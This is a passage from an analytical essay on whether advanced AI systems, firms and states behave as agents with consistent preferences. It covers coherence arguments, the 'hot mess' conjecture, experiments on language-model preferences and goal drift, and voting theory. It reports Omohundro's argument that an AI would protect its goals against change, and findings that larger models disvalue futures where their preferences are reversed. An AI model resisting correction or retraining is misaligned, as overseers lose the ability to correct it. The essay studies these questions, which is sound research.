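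Unselfish preferences can win if people can recognise them. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Selfish players always defect. A few newcomers value mutual cooperation so much that they prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. They defect against selfish players but can cooperate with each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 1.01 while everyone else averages 1. Alger and Weibull's formula gives 1.99, apparently because it swaps the two groups' shares, but the newcomers do better either way.

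Selection can also favour visible aggression. In another game, two people who fight lose 1 each, two who share get 2 each, and a fighter gets 4 from someone who backs down and gets nothing. Against each other, selfish players fight two thirds of the time and average 2/3. Someone who is known always to fight does better at first, because selfish opponents back down. These committed fighters spread until they make up 10/13 (about 77%) of the population, and the rest are selfish players. By then they meet one another so often that everyone averages only 2/13. Selection has left everyone worse off, although each person is still maximising a utility function.

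Friedman's argument has a similar problem when there are only a few firms. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed, in a model that Alger and Weibull discuss, that owners can make more profit by hiring managers who do not maximise it. Suppose two firms make a product that costs $10 a unit and sells for $40 minus the total number of units. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns $100. If one owner instead rewards sales so heavily that her manager counts only a quarter of the costs, he makes 15 units, and the other manager, who knows about the contract, cuts production to 7.5. The first firm then earns $112.50 and the second, which still maximises profit, earns $56.25. But if both owners choose the contracts that are best for them given the other's, each firm earns $72 rather than $100, which puts them in the same position as the states with night shifts.

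Selection can also favour moral preferences that nobody can see if similar people meet often. Families are an example, because a child with a rare inherited trait may have a sibling who shares it. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from strategy x against strategy y. Alger and Weibull find that selection then favours people who maximise

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where κ is the probability that someone with a rare trait meets another person who has it. The second term is the payoff if the other person did the same, so these people partly ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the cooperation game above, people with a κ of 1/2 would cooperate a third of the time and average about 1.56, whereas selfish players would get 1.

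When others can see an agent's preferences, the agent has an incentive to fake them. A firm or state that gains from looking committed might gain more by only pretending to be, then doing whatever serves its interests best. Alger and Weibull consider whether signals that are hard to fake, such as blushing or uncontrollable anger, could prevent this, and they describe work on populations of honest types and mimics. They also point out that institutions change the payoff to each strategy, so preferences and institutions probably evolve together in ways that economists do not yet understand well. When preferences are private and the population is large enough, selection can still favour self-interest. A future with a handful of great powers that know one another well would meet neither condition, and the powers that survived could be rational but vengeful.

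## Whether advanced AI must have consistent preferences

Inconsistent preferences put an AI system at a competitive disadvantage only if competitors find them. A capable system might look for its own inconsistencies and repair them before anyone exploited them. Forecasters could then treat advanced AI systems as rational agents even where selection is too weak or erratic to make them rational.

### From losses to self-repair

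A money pump can ruin an agent quickly. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and pays 1 coin for each swap. If it starts with A and 100 coins, after three swaps it has A again and 97 coins. After 33 such rounds it has 1 coin left.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would try to remove flaws such as inconsistent preferences. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, he pointed out that these flaws can lead to losses even when nobody is exploiting them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste a lot of money driving between them. Markets and evolution put pressure only on the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting, but an AI that examines its own design can consider every possible flaw. It has a reason to eliminate all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

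Omohundro thought this process would lead towards an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent would normally protect its goals, because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had. A robot that cared only about winning at chess would refuse to become one that cared only about draughts, because it would then win fewer chess games.

The argument combines three claims: that inconsistency is costly, that capable agents will remove it, and that they will replace it with a single fixed goal. An agent might lose money through its inconsistency and never remove it. It might also remove every inconsistency without adopting a single fixed goal.

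### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems behind the argument predict very little, because any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could rate the history it produced above every other history.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, shows that preferences that look circular can instead be preferences that change over time. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. It may like bananas best at noon, carrots best at one o'clock and apples best at two, in which case it paid three pence and got what it wanted each time. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019)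 concluded that Shah was broadly right but that the issue was more complex. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, though not in his main point.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but claims that the argument misses an important link between consistency and pursuing goals. One way to restore a link is to restrict what the agent can care about. Suppose it values only the fruit and money it has at the end of the day, and prefers more money to less. If it makes three trades and ends up with the apple it started with and three pence less, no utility function of this kind fits its behaviour, because it would have done better by refusing all three. Predicting that an agent will avoid such trades therefore depends on the restriction, which has to come from knowledge of the agent. Bales suggests looking for this knowledge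 in how developers train AI systems, or in reasons to expect successful agents to have simple goals.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) is probably the best reply to Shah. If inconsistency makes an agent lose things it cares about, there is pressure from the agent itself, its makers or its competitors to remove the inconsistency. Shah's objection is about what the theorems imply without further assumptions, so it doesn't apply to this pressure. The strength of the pressure depends on how much the agent loses and who can do something about it.

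### Agents that leave options unranked

Many writers on AI had said that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose dominated strategies, which leave it worse off than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the mathematics does not establish even this claim about losses.

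Thornley found that none of the theorems people cite shows that advanced AI must have consistent preferences to avoid losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes which preferences a utility function can represent and is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

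The weak point is completeness. Thornley imagines someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they considered the two equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference, in which case the options are unranked rather than equal. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) note that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to accommodate them.

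A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference against this, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back in return for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against this either, and if it accepts again, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album. It ranks the egg minus a dollar below the egg, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It therefore loses nothing by its own standards and doesn't have to fill the gap in its preferences.

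The rule also never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent can keep A or give it up for a later choice between B and C. The rule could force it to choose against its preferences only if it preferred A to B, so that the rule excluded B, and also preferred B to C. But by transitivity it would then prefer A to C as well, so it would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and kept A.

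Surprises are harder to handle. If the album burns and the trader offers the egg for a dollar, the agent has to choose between the egg minus a dollar and nothing. It ranks both below the egg it turned down, so the rule forbids both, and a sensible agent would need an exception. Thornley can fairly reply that the fire caused this loss, not the gap in the agent's preferences. An agent also has to remember what it has turned down, because one that compares each offer only with what it currently holds can still lose the dollar.

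Shah answered with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no sequence of switches can drain money from it, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and that requiring a price for every switch already assumes the agent can compare any two worlds. Shah granted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd and thought that critics had already made the underlying point.

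Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. He finds a gap in the argument for continuity instead. An agent that violates this condition might pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. The agent gets a little safety each time, so nobody can guarantee it a loss, even though its spending looks extravagant.

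The claim that inconsistency leaves an agent worse off holds up best for circular preferences. Incomplete preferences need not harm an agent, so it could fix every flaw that does and still leave many options unranked.

### Flaws that nobody exploits

Even circular preferences do no harm if no one exploits them and the agent doesn't cycle through its options on its own. Bales points out that a would-be exploiter has to know about the preferences, want to profit from them and be able to offer the right trades. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can exploit them. Consistent preferences also give little protection against common forms of exploitation, such as fraud, threats or the use of superior knowledge of the stock market. An AI might protect itself better by learning about finance than by making its preferences consistent.

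Suppose one deal in 10,000 sends the agent round its circle once, at a cost of 3 coins. Its average loss is 0.0003 coins per deal. If checking its preferences would cost 0.001 coins per deal, the agent does better to leave them alone. Something like this may explain why company boards still decide by majority vote. Bales notes that majority voting can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent.

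However, someone who finds a circle in an agent's preferences has no reason to stop after one round. The agent with 100 coins, losing 3 each round, has only 1 left after 33 rounds, and the trader can tell others how to do the same. AI systems may be unusually exposed, because a person who obtained a copy of one could privately test millions of offers on it. On the other hand, an agent with a decent memory might notice after the first round that it had lost 3 coins and gained nothing. It could then fix that flaw without searching for all the others.

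Bales similarly expects such considerations to push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI might therefore be almost perfectly consistent when it trades with people, but not in situations that never arise in practice. This weaker conclusion is enough for predicting ordinary business, but it is much less useful for forecasting what an AI would do with a galaxy, since nothing would have tested its preferences about galaxies.

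### Whether an agent would repair itself

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. An agent with inconsistent preferences will fix them only if it wants to, and one whose preferences are circular may dislike something about every consistent set it could adopt.

The agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C can remove the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. That gives it three consistent rankings to choose from:

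- C first, then B, then A
- B first, then A, then C
- A first, then C, then B

Suppose it builds a successor with the first ranking. The successor will pay a coin to swap A for C, but the original prefers A to C, so it sees the successor as paying to make things worse. Bales uses a case like this to argue that an AI may have a reason not to make its successors consistent. The other two rankings have the same drawback, and the original preferences give no reason to choose any one of the three over the others.

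Omohundro's argument can still hold when the danger of exploitation is real. A successor with the first ranking pays at most 2 coins to get from A to C and then stops trading, while the original could lose all 100. Most agents that cared about their coins would accept one unwelcome preference to avoid that loss. If nobody is exploiting the agent's circular preferences, it gains nothing by changing them and ends up with a preference it doesn't want.

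Time inconsistency gives an agent a clearer motive to make its preferences consistent. An AI manager might want to keep a reserve for emergencies but know that on Friday it will want to spend it. On Thursday it has good reason to rewrite itself so that it will still want to save. But if it can rewrite itself on Thursday, it can probably do so again on Friday, so the change may last only if it also gives up some control over its own design.

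Repairing inconsistent preferences also takes computing power. A description of the world with only 50 yes-or-no features allows about a quadrillion states, and Bales notes that calculating expected utility over very detailed descriptions is intractable. Using only ten features cuts this to 1,024 states but leaves out nearly everything. A real agent would have to approximate, so its preferences would probably remain somewhat inconsistent even if it wanted to be rational.

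### Whether intelligence brings consistency

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that AI systems will even move in the direction Omohundro expected. His "hot mess theory" is the conjecture that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single fixed goal explains less of what they do. People, for example, seem to be the smartest animals, and they constantly change their minds and undermine their own plans. He argues that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

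Some arithmetic supports this. If an agent decided its preference between each pair of options by tossing a coin, its preferences among three options would avoid circles 75% of the time. With n options the probability is

n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2),

which is about 12% for five options and one in ten million for ten. Real agents do not toss coins, and one that gave every option a score would never have circular preferences at all. But an agent that draws more distinctions has more opportunities to contradict itself. Bales mentions a related finding, that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory.

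Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain each one's behaviour. In every category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

He calls the results suggestive rather than definitive. The judges disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have confused it with how easy behaviour is to understand. For example, a crow might be as single-minded as a sea anemone but do many more things that puzzle us. He also allows that very intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as Omohundro predicts.

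Even if the conjecture is true, incoherent agents could still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that applies 30% of a capability of 100 would therefore be more effective than one that applies 80% of a capability of 10, with a score of 30 rather than 8. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that the important question is how much a system influences its environment.

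In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have since tested the conjecture on AI models. They divided the models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varied between attempts (variance), and defined incoherence as variance's share of the total. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer, but the effect of model size depended on the experiment. They conclude that greater scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

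*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the share of a model's error due to variance is little guide to how dangerous the model is. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.05 while variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, this measure of incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, even though the model makes less error overall and varies less. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. Variance is also different from having inconsistent preferences. An archer with a shaky hand may miss on every side of the target and still want only to hit the centre. The experiments therefore count against the idea that models become uniformly more predictable as they improve, but they leave open whether the models' preferences are circular.

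### Whether repair leads to one fixed goal

Training might give an AI many separate drives, each active in particular circumstances. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues, with low confidence, that such drives describe people and animals better than a fixed utility function does. A travel assistant, for example, might pay up to $80 to save a customer an hour when booking flights, but accept $20 for an hour's delay when booking trains. If a customer could transfer hours between the two, someone could buy an hour from the assistant for $20 and sell it back for $80.

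*Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. These replicators waste effort, so those with better-organised reflexes should outgrow them. This is a good reason to expect cycles that use up resources to disappear from a collection of drives. But replicators, like traders in a market, can do well without a complete and stable ranking of all outcomes.

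The travel assistant's flaw can also be fixed in many ways. It could value an hour at $20, $80 or anything in between, as long as it used the same figure for flights and trains. Or it could keep both figures and refuse any deal that combined the two kinds of journey. The pressure to avoid losses favours consistent prices but doesn't determine what they are. One reply to *Contra strong coherence* is that the AI systems that decide humanity's fate will still be those that choose whichever plan best serves a single goal. Someone may well choose to design such a system, and it could be formidable, but not every capable AI would become one by removing its flaws.

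Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its goals is stronger if the AI already has a consistent ranking of outcomes, because it can use that ranking to judge any proposed change. He mentions exceptions, such as an AI that might add a desire for costly revenge to its goals and show the new goals to its rivals so that they would believe its threats. An AI with circular or unstable preferences has no consistent ranking to protect. If it did settle its goals permanently, they could depend on how it happened to resolve the inconsistencies.

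## How consistent the preferences of current AI systems are

Researchers can test current AI systems for consistency more thoroughly than they can test people, because they can give a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the same choice twenty times without it remembering its earlier answers. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Their results differ partly because some teams looked for a ranking underlying thousands of answers, while others looked at how easily a single answer changes.

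### A utility function fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events by answering A or B. The 500 events, each described briefly, included receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. By default, the researchers used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on those whose relative ranking was still unclear. They asked about each selected pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each event.

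Models often give mixed answers. If one chooses the kayak over a coffee mug 16 times in 20, a fixed ranking cannot explain the other four answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a random-utility model, in which the value of each event varies from one answer to the next around an average. With averages μ and variances σ², the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

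where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose every variance is 0.25, and the mug, the kayak and a horse have averages of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The model should then choose the kayak over the mug 80% of the time, and the horse over the kayak 80% of the time. It should also choose the horse over the mug more than 95% of the time, which researchers can check if they leave that pair out when they fit the values. On pairs left out in this way, Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted 92.0% of the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same method predicted 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

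More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, generally came closer to the conditions for a rational agent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for coin tossing. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average value of its prizes. Across the models, the correlation between MMLU score and the error in these valuations was −0.87. The trend fits Omohundro's expectation of growing consistency better than Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture of growing disorder, although it came from training, not from models repairing their own preferences.

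The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a stand-in for it. A model that chooses the same event in 18 of 20 answers has a confidence of 90% on that pair. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%, while random answers gave 58.7%, because twenty coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly. But a complete ranking can count two events as equally good, so an even split doesn't show that the ranking is incomplete. A model that cannot rank two events still has to pick one, just as a person forced to choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would. Forced choices therefore measure how decisive a model is but cannot detect gaps in its ranking.

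The newest models in the study date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. As of October 2026, they are several generations behind the best systems. The trend may have continued since, but MMLU would be a poor way to check, because the best models in the study already scored close to 90% on it.

### How wording and format move the answers

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability in models of about the same age: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The researchers gave the models 180 survey questions with four possible answers and changed only the presentation. In one version the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and in another they ran the other way. The researchers also varied whether the model had to reply with an answer's number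 or its words.

These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries to the same questions was 0.114, so reversing the list could matter more than a typical difference between countries. If one answer in three moved by one step, the average shift would be about 0.11.

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. The effect of the format depended heavily on the subject. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on preferences between a long-term and a short-term outlook, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach had effects of 0.064 to 0.367. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects of at most 0.088.

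Mazeika and colleagues had also varied how they presented their questions. They translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The values they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout. This is compatible with the large shifts in the surveys, because a correlation across 500 events mostly reflects big differences, such as the one between a coffee mug and an asteroid strike, which a typing error is unlikely to reverse. Changes in format could still alter many answers about cover letters, where the options are much closer in value.

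The fitted values also average over both orders of the options, which removes inconsistency caused by order before consistency is measured. When two events were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever event had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have no neutral answer. Treating such pairs as ties made the fitted values better at predicting choices, which supports this reading. An agent that always takes the first of two equally good options loses nothing, but the person who orders the options gains some influence over the outcome.

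The two teams disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues then asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had one. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

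That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-4o's developers had probably trained it to avoid ranking nationalities openly, so the neutral answer could hide a real leaning that affects its behaviour elsewhere. Adding one life to one side, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would make the test more informative. If a model still has no preference between eleven lives in one country and ten in another, it has left the options unranked. If it reliably chooses the ten when it has no neutral option, the leaning is probably real.

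### Preferences about time

Consistent answers on one day do not guarantee stable plans. Mazeika and colleagues offered models either $1,000 immediately or another sum after a delay of between one month and five years. From the choices they worked out how quickly each model discounts the future. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and fitted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. On such a curve, the present value of a sum r after t months is

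V = r/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 0.1 and the choice is between $1,000 in twelve months and $1,500 in eighteen. The present values are about $455 and $536, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,500 is worth only $938, so the agent takes the smaller sum although it has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter, who reduces the value by the same percentage for every month of delay, never changes its mind in this way.

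Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. It is also the textbook cause of time inconsistency, so more capable models may have had more orderly rankings but less stable plans. However, the team did not observe any model abandoning a plan, and a model's preferences would reverse only if it measured delays from the moment of each new question rather than from a fixed date it remembers. The team also excluded models without a consistent discount curve from the main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses similar choices to measure time preference and acknowledges that AI systems may need different discount functions from people. Researchers would also have to check whether a curve fitted in one context holds in others.

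### Repeated errors and random errors

Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes rather than preferences. They usually gave each model at least 30 attempts at each question to see whether it kept making the same mistake. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025.

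The programming tasks show how their measure of incoherence, the variance's share of total error, works in practice. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = bias² + variance = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p, the probability of passing the test. A model that never passes therefore has an incoherence of 0%, and one that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 90%, so a better model can look less coherent. The measure is more informative for comparing sets of attempts with the same total error. For example, code that always passes the same half of its tests and fails the rest has an incoherence of 0%, while code that passes each test half the time has an incoherence of 50%.

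The finding about longer reasoning largely avoids this problem. For each science question, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. The same happened on SWE-bench when models took more actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions might explain why models are more erratic when they reason for longer. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could plausibly lead to any of them. This is a good reason to doubt that long reasoning itself makes models erratic, but it matters less for predicting what they will do, because agents working on difficult problems will often face questions that allow many plausible lines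 of argument.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at following a steady path to it.

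*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points to Gemma 3, another family of models, whose incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that two of the three experiments in its main comparison found more incoherence with greater intelligence. Those two are the experiment with small optimiser networks and his earlier survey of people's opinions, neither of which directly measures how a full-sized language model behaves. The evidence better supports his more cautious claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

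Random behaviour can also be part of a consistent strategy. One reader of the critique noted that the best strategy in some games is to vary one's moves at random, as when a general picks pikes, cavalry and archers with equal probability. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. After the criticism, the team acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their blog post to define the measure more narrowly.

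Some of the randomness is easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for one-off actions such as a government signing a treaty. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets, and they worry that consistent errors could become the larger problem when developers train a system towards the wrong target.

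### Whether agents keep to a goal

Many AI agents now work for long periods towards an assigned goal, and their tendency to depart from it over time is called goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Some agents faced competing goals, and others had to pursue a different goal temporarily as a means to the main one. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and the researchers pressured them to abandon the goal.

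Newer agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent agents kept to this goal well under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted away from the goal, they often continued in the same direction.

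This weakness could matter even if each new generation of agents is better than the last. An agent that takes over a long project has to learn from its predecessor's notes, and may treat old mistakes as part of the assignment. The inspectors who compared each AI enforcer with the original, not just its parent, would catch this drift if they tested the enforcer with the records it used, but might miss it if they tested the enforcer with an empty memory.

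### From answers to goals

The hedge-fund experiment tests whether a model sticks to a goal that people gave it. A model's own preferences might have little influence on such work, or might affect it only where the instructions are vague. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this influence by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value a little over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the fitted values describe more than a habit of choosing between two letters, but a rational agent with those values would name the highest-valued option every time.

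Other studies, such as *Alignment Revisited* (2025), compare the principles a model states with the choices it makes in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of questioning affects the difference between the two. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models chose between actions in everyday dilemmas, then chose again after the researchers named the values behind each action. Larger models generally kept to their decisions more often, and so did models after alignment training, with Llama 3 8B as an exception. But these decisions are also just written answers, and the models gave up nothing by making them.

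Developers can also change these preferences fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on choices outside the training data rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Larger models gave lower value to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much as Omohundro would predict, but the team found no sign that current models actively resist such changes. For now, the stability of a model's preferences over the years depends mainly on whether its developer retrains or replaces it.

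None of these experiments gave a model lasting power or let it decide what to do with a galaxy. A model's ranking of kayaks and coffee mugs, or its success at running a simulated fund, is weak evidence about such choices. Instructions can also affect a model's behaviour more than its own ranking does. A company could use one copy of a model to sell its products and another to buy supplies, so that one tries to raise prices and the other tries to lower them. Both copies might pursue their goals very consistently, but neither goal would appear in the utility function researchers had fitted to the model.

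## Whether many actors can behave as one agent

A company that uses one copy of an AI model to sell and another to buy may have a single goal, since both copies make it money. Forecasters often treat firms, states and alliances as single rational agents for this reason. The simplification is reasonable if one owner decides everything or if the members want the same things. If they want different things, the group needs a way to combine their rankings of the options, and the combined ranking can be inconsistent even when each member's ranking is consistent.

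### Majorities that run in a circle

The French mathematician Condorcet described the standard example in 1785. Suppose three ministers can afford only one project and rank the possibilities like this:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Canal | Railway | School |
| Ben | Railway | School | Canal |
| Cora | School | Canal | Railway |

Ada and Cora prefer the canal to the railway, Ada and Ben prefer the railway to the school, and Ben and Cora prefer the school to the canal. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. A chair who wants the school would put the canal against the railway first, because the canal would win that vote and then lose to the school.

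If three voters ranked three options at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time. Majority preferences contain no circle if the options lie on a single scale, such as a small, a medium and a large budget, and each minister likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite. The budget favoured by the minister in the middle of that scale then beats every alternative, so a forecaster can treat the government as if that minister ran it.

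Dividing money has no such scale. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora each hold 30 coins, and Cora controls the agenda. She first proposes 45 coins each for Ada and Ben and none for herself, and both accept. She then proposes 0, 50 and 40, which she and Ben support, and finally 10, 0 and 80, which she and Ada support. Three majority votes have given Cora 80 of the 90 coins. The voting rule does not prevent this, though ministers who saw where the votes were leading might refuse the first offer.

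In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem in general. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever every member does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how the members rank those two. Every rule that meets these conditions makes one member a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

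A points system avoids circles but still fails Arrow's test. Suppose each minister's first choice gets 2 points and the second choice gets 1. Three ministers rank canal, railway, school, and two rank railway, school, canal. The railway wins by 7 points to the canal's 6. If the two ministers now move the school to last place, the canal wins by 8 points to 7, although no minister has changed their ranking of the canal against the railway. The two ministers would then have a reason to lie and rank the school second, so that the railway wins.

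### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only the order of each member's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group can do better if it also knows which gambles its members would accept. Suppose every member maximises expected utility, the group does too, and all of them use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

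W = Σ a_i u_i,

where a_i is the weight of member i. In the other direction, any such sum gives the group a complete and transitive ranking.

This can break Condorcet's circle. Suppose each minister's first choice has a utility of 1 and the last 0. Ada's second choice, the railway, gets 0.9 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and a 90% chance of the canal with a 10% chance of the school. Suppose Ben's second choice is worth 0.2 and Cora's 0.5. With equal weights, the railway scores 1.9, the canal 1.5 and the school 1.2. But if Cora's weight doubles, the school wins with 2.2. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the ministers still have to agree on them or fight over them.

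The assumption of shared probabilities is also demanding. Suppose two states each think they have an 80% chance of winning a war against the other. Each values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a treaty at 0.6, so both prefer war. A joint agent that weighted the states equally would overrule them and choose the treaty, whatever probability it used, because exactly one state can win, which makes the total value of war 1, compared with 1.2 for the treaty. That may be wise, but neither state would want to give such an agent control of its army until its own beliefs had changed.

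Some groups would also reject Harsanyi's conditions because they care about fairness. If two equally deserving people need the same kidney, the weighted sum is the same whether one of them is simply given it or a coin toss decides. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss seems better. A group can reasonably agree with him, but it then violates independence, so it is not an expected-utility maximiser over who gets the kidney.

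### Members with different time horizons

A group whose preferences don't form a cycle today may still abandon its plans. *Collective Dynamic Choice*, by the economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), studies people who discount the future and must share a common stream of consumption. If their discount rates differ at all, any efficient method of combining their utilities is time inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. A method is efficient if it never picks a plan when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* shows that this result holds even if the members value consumption at any given moment in the same way.

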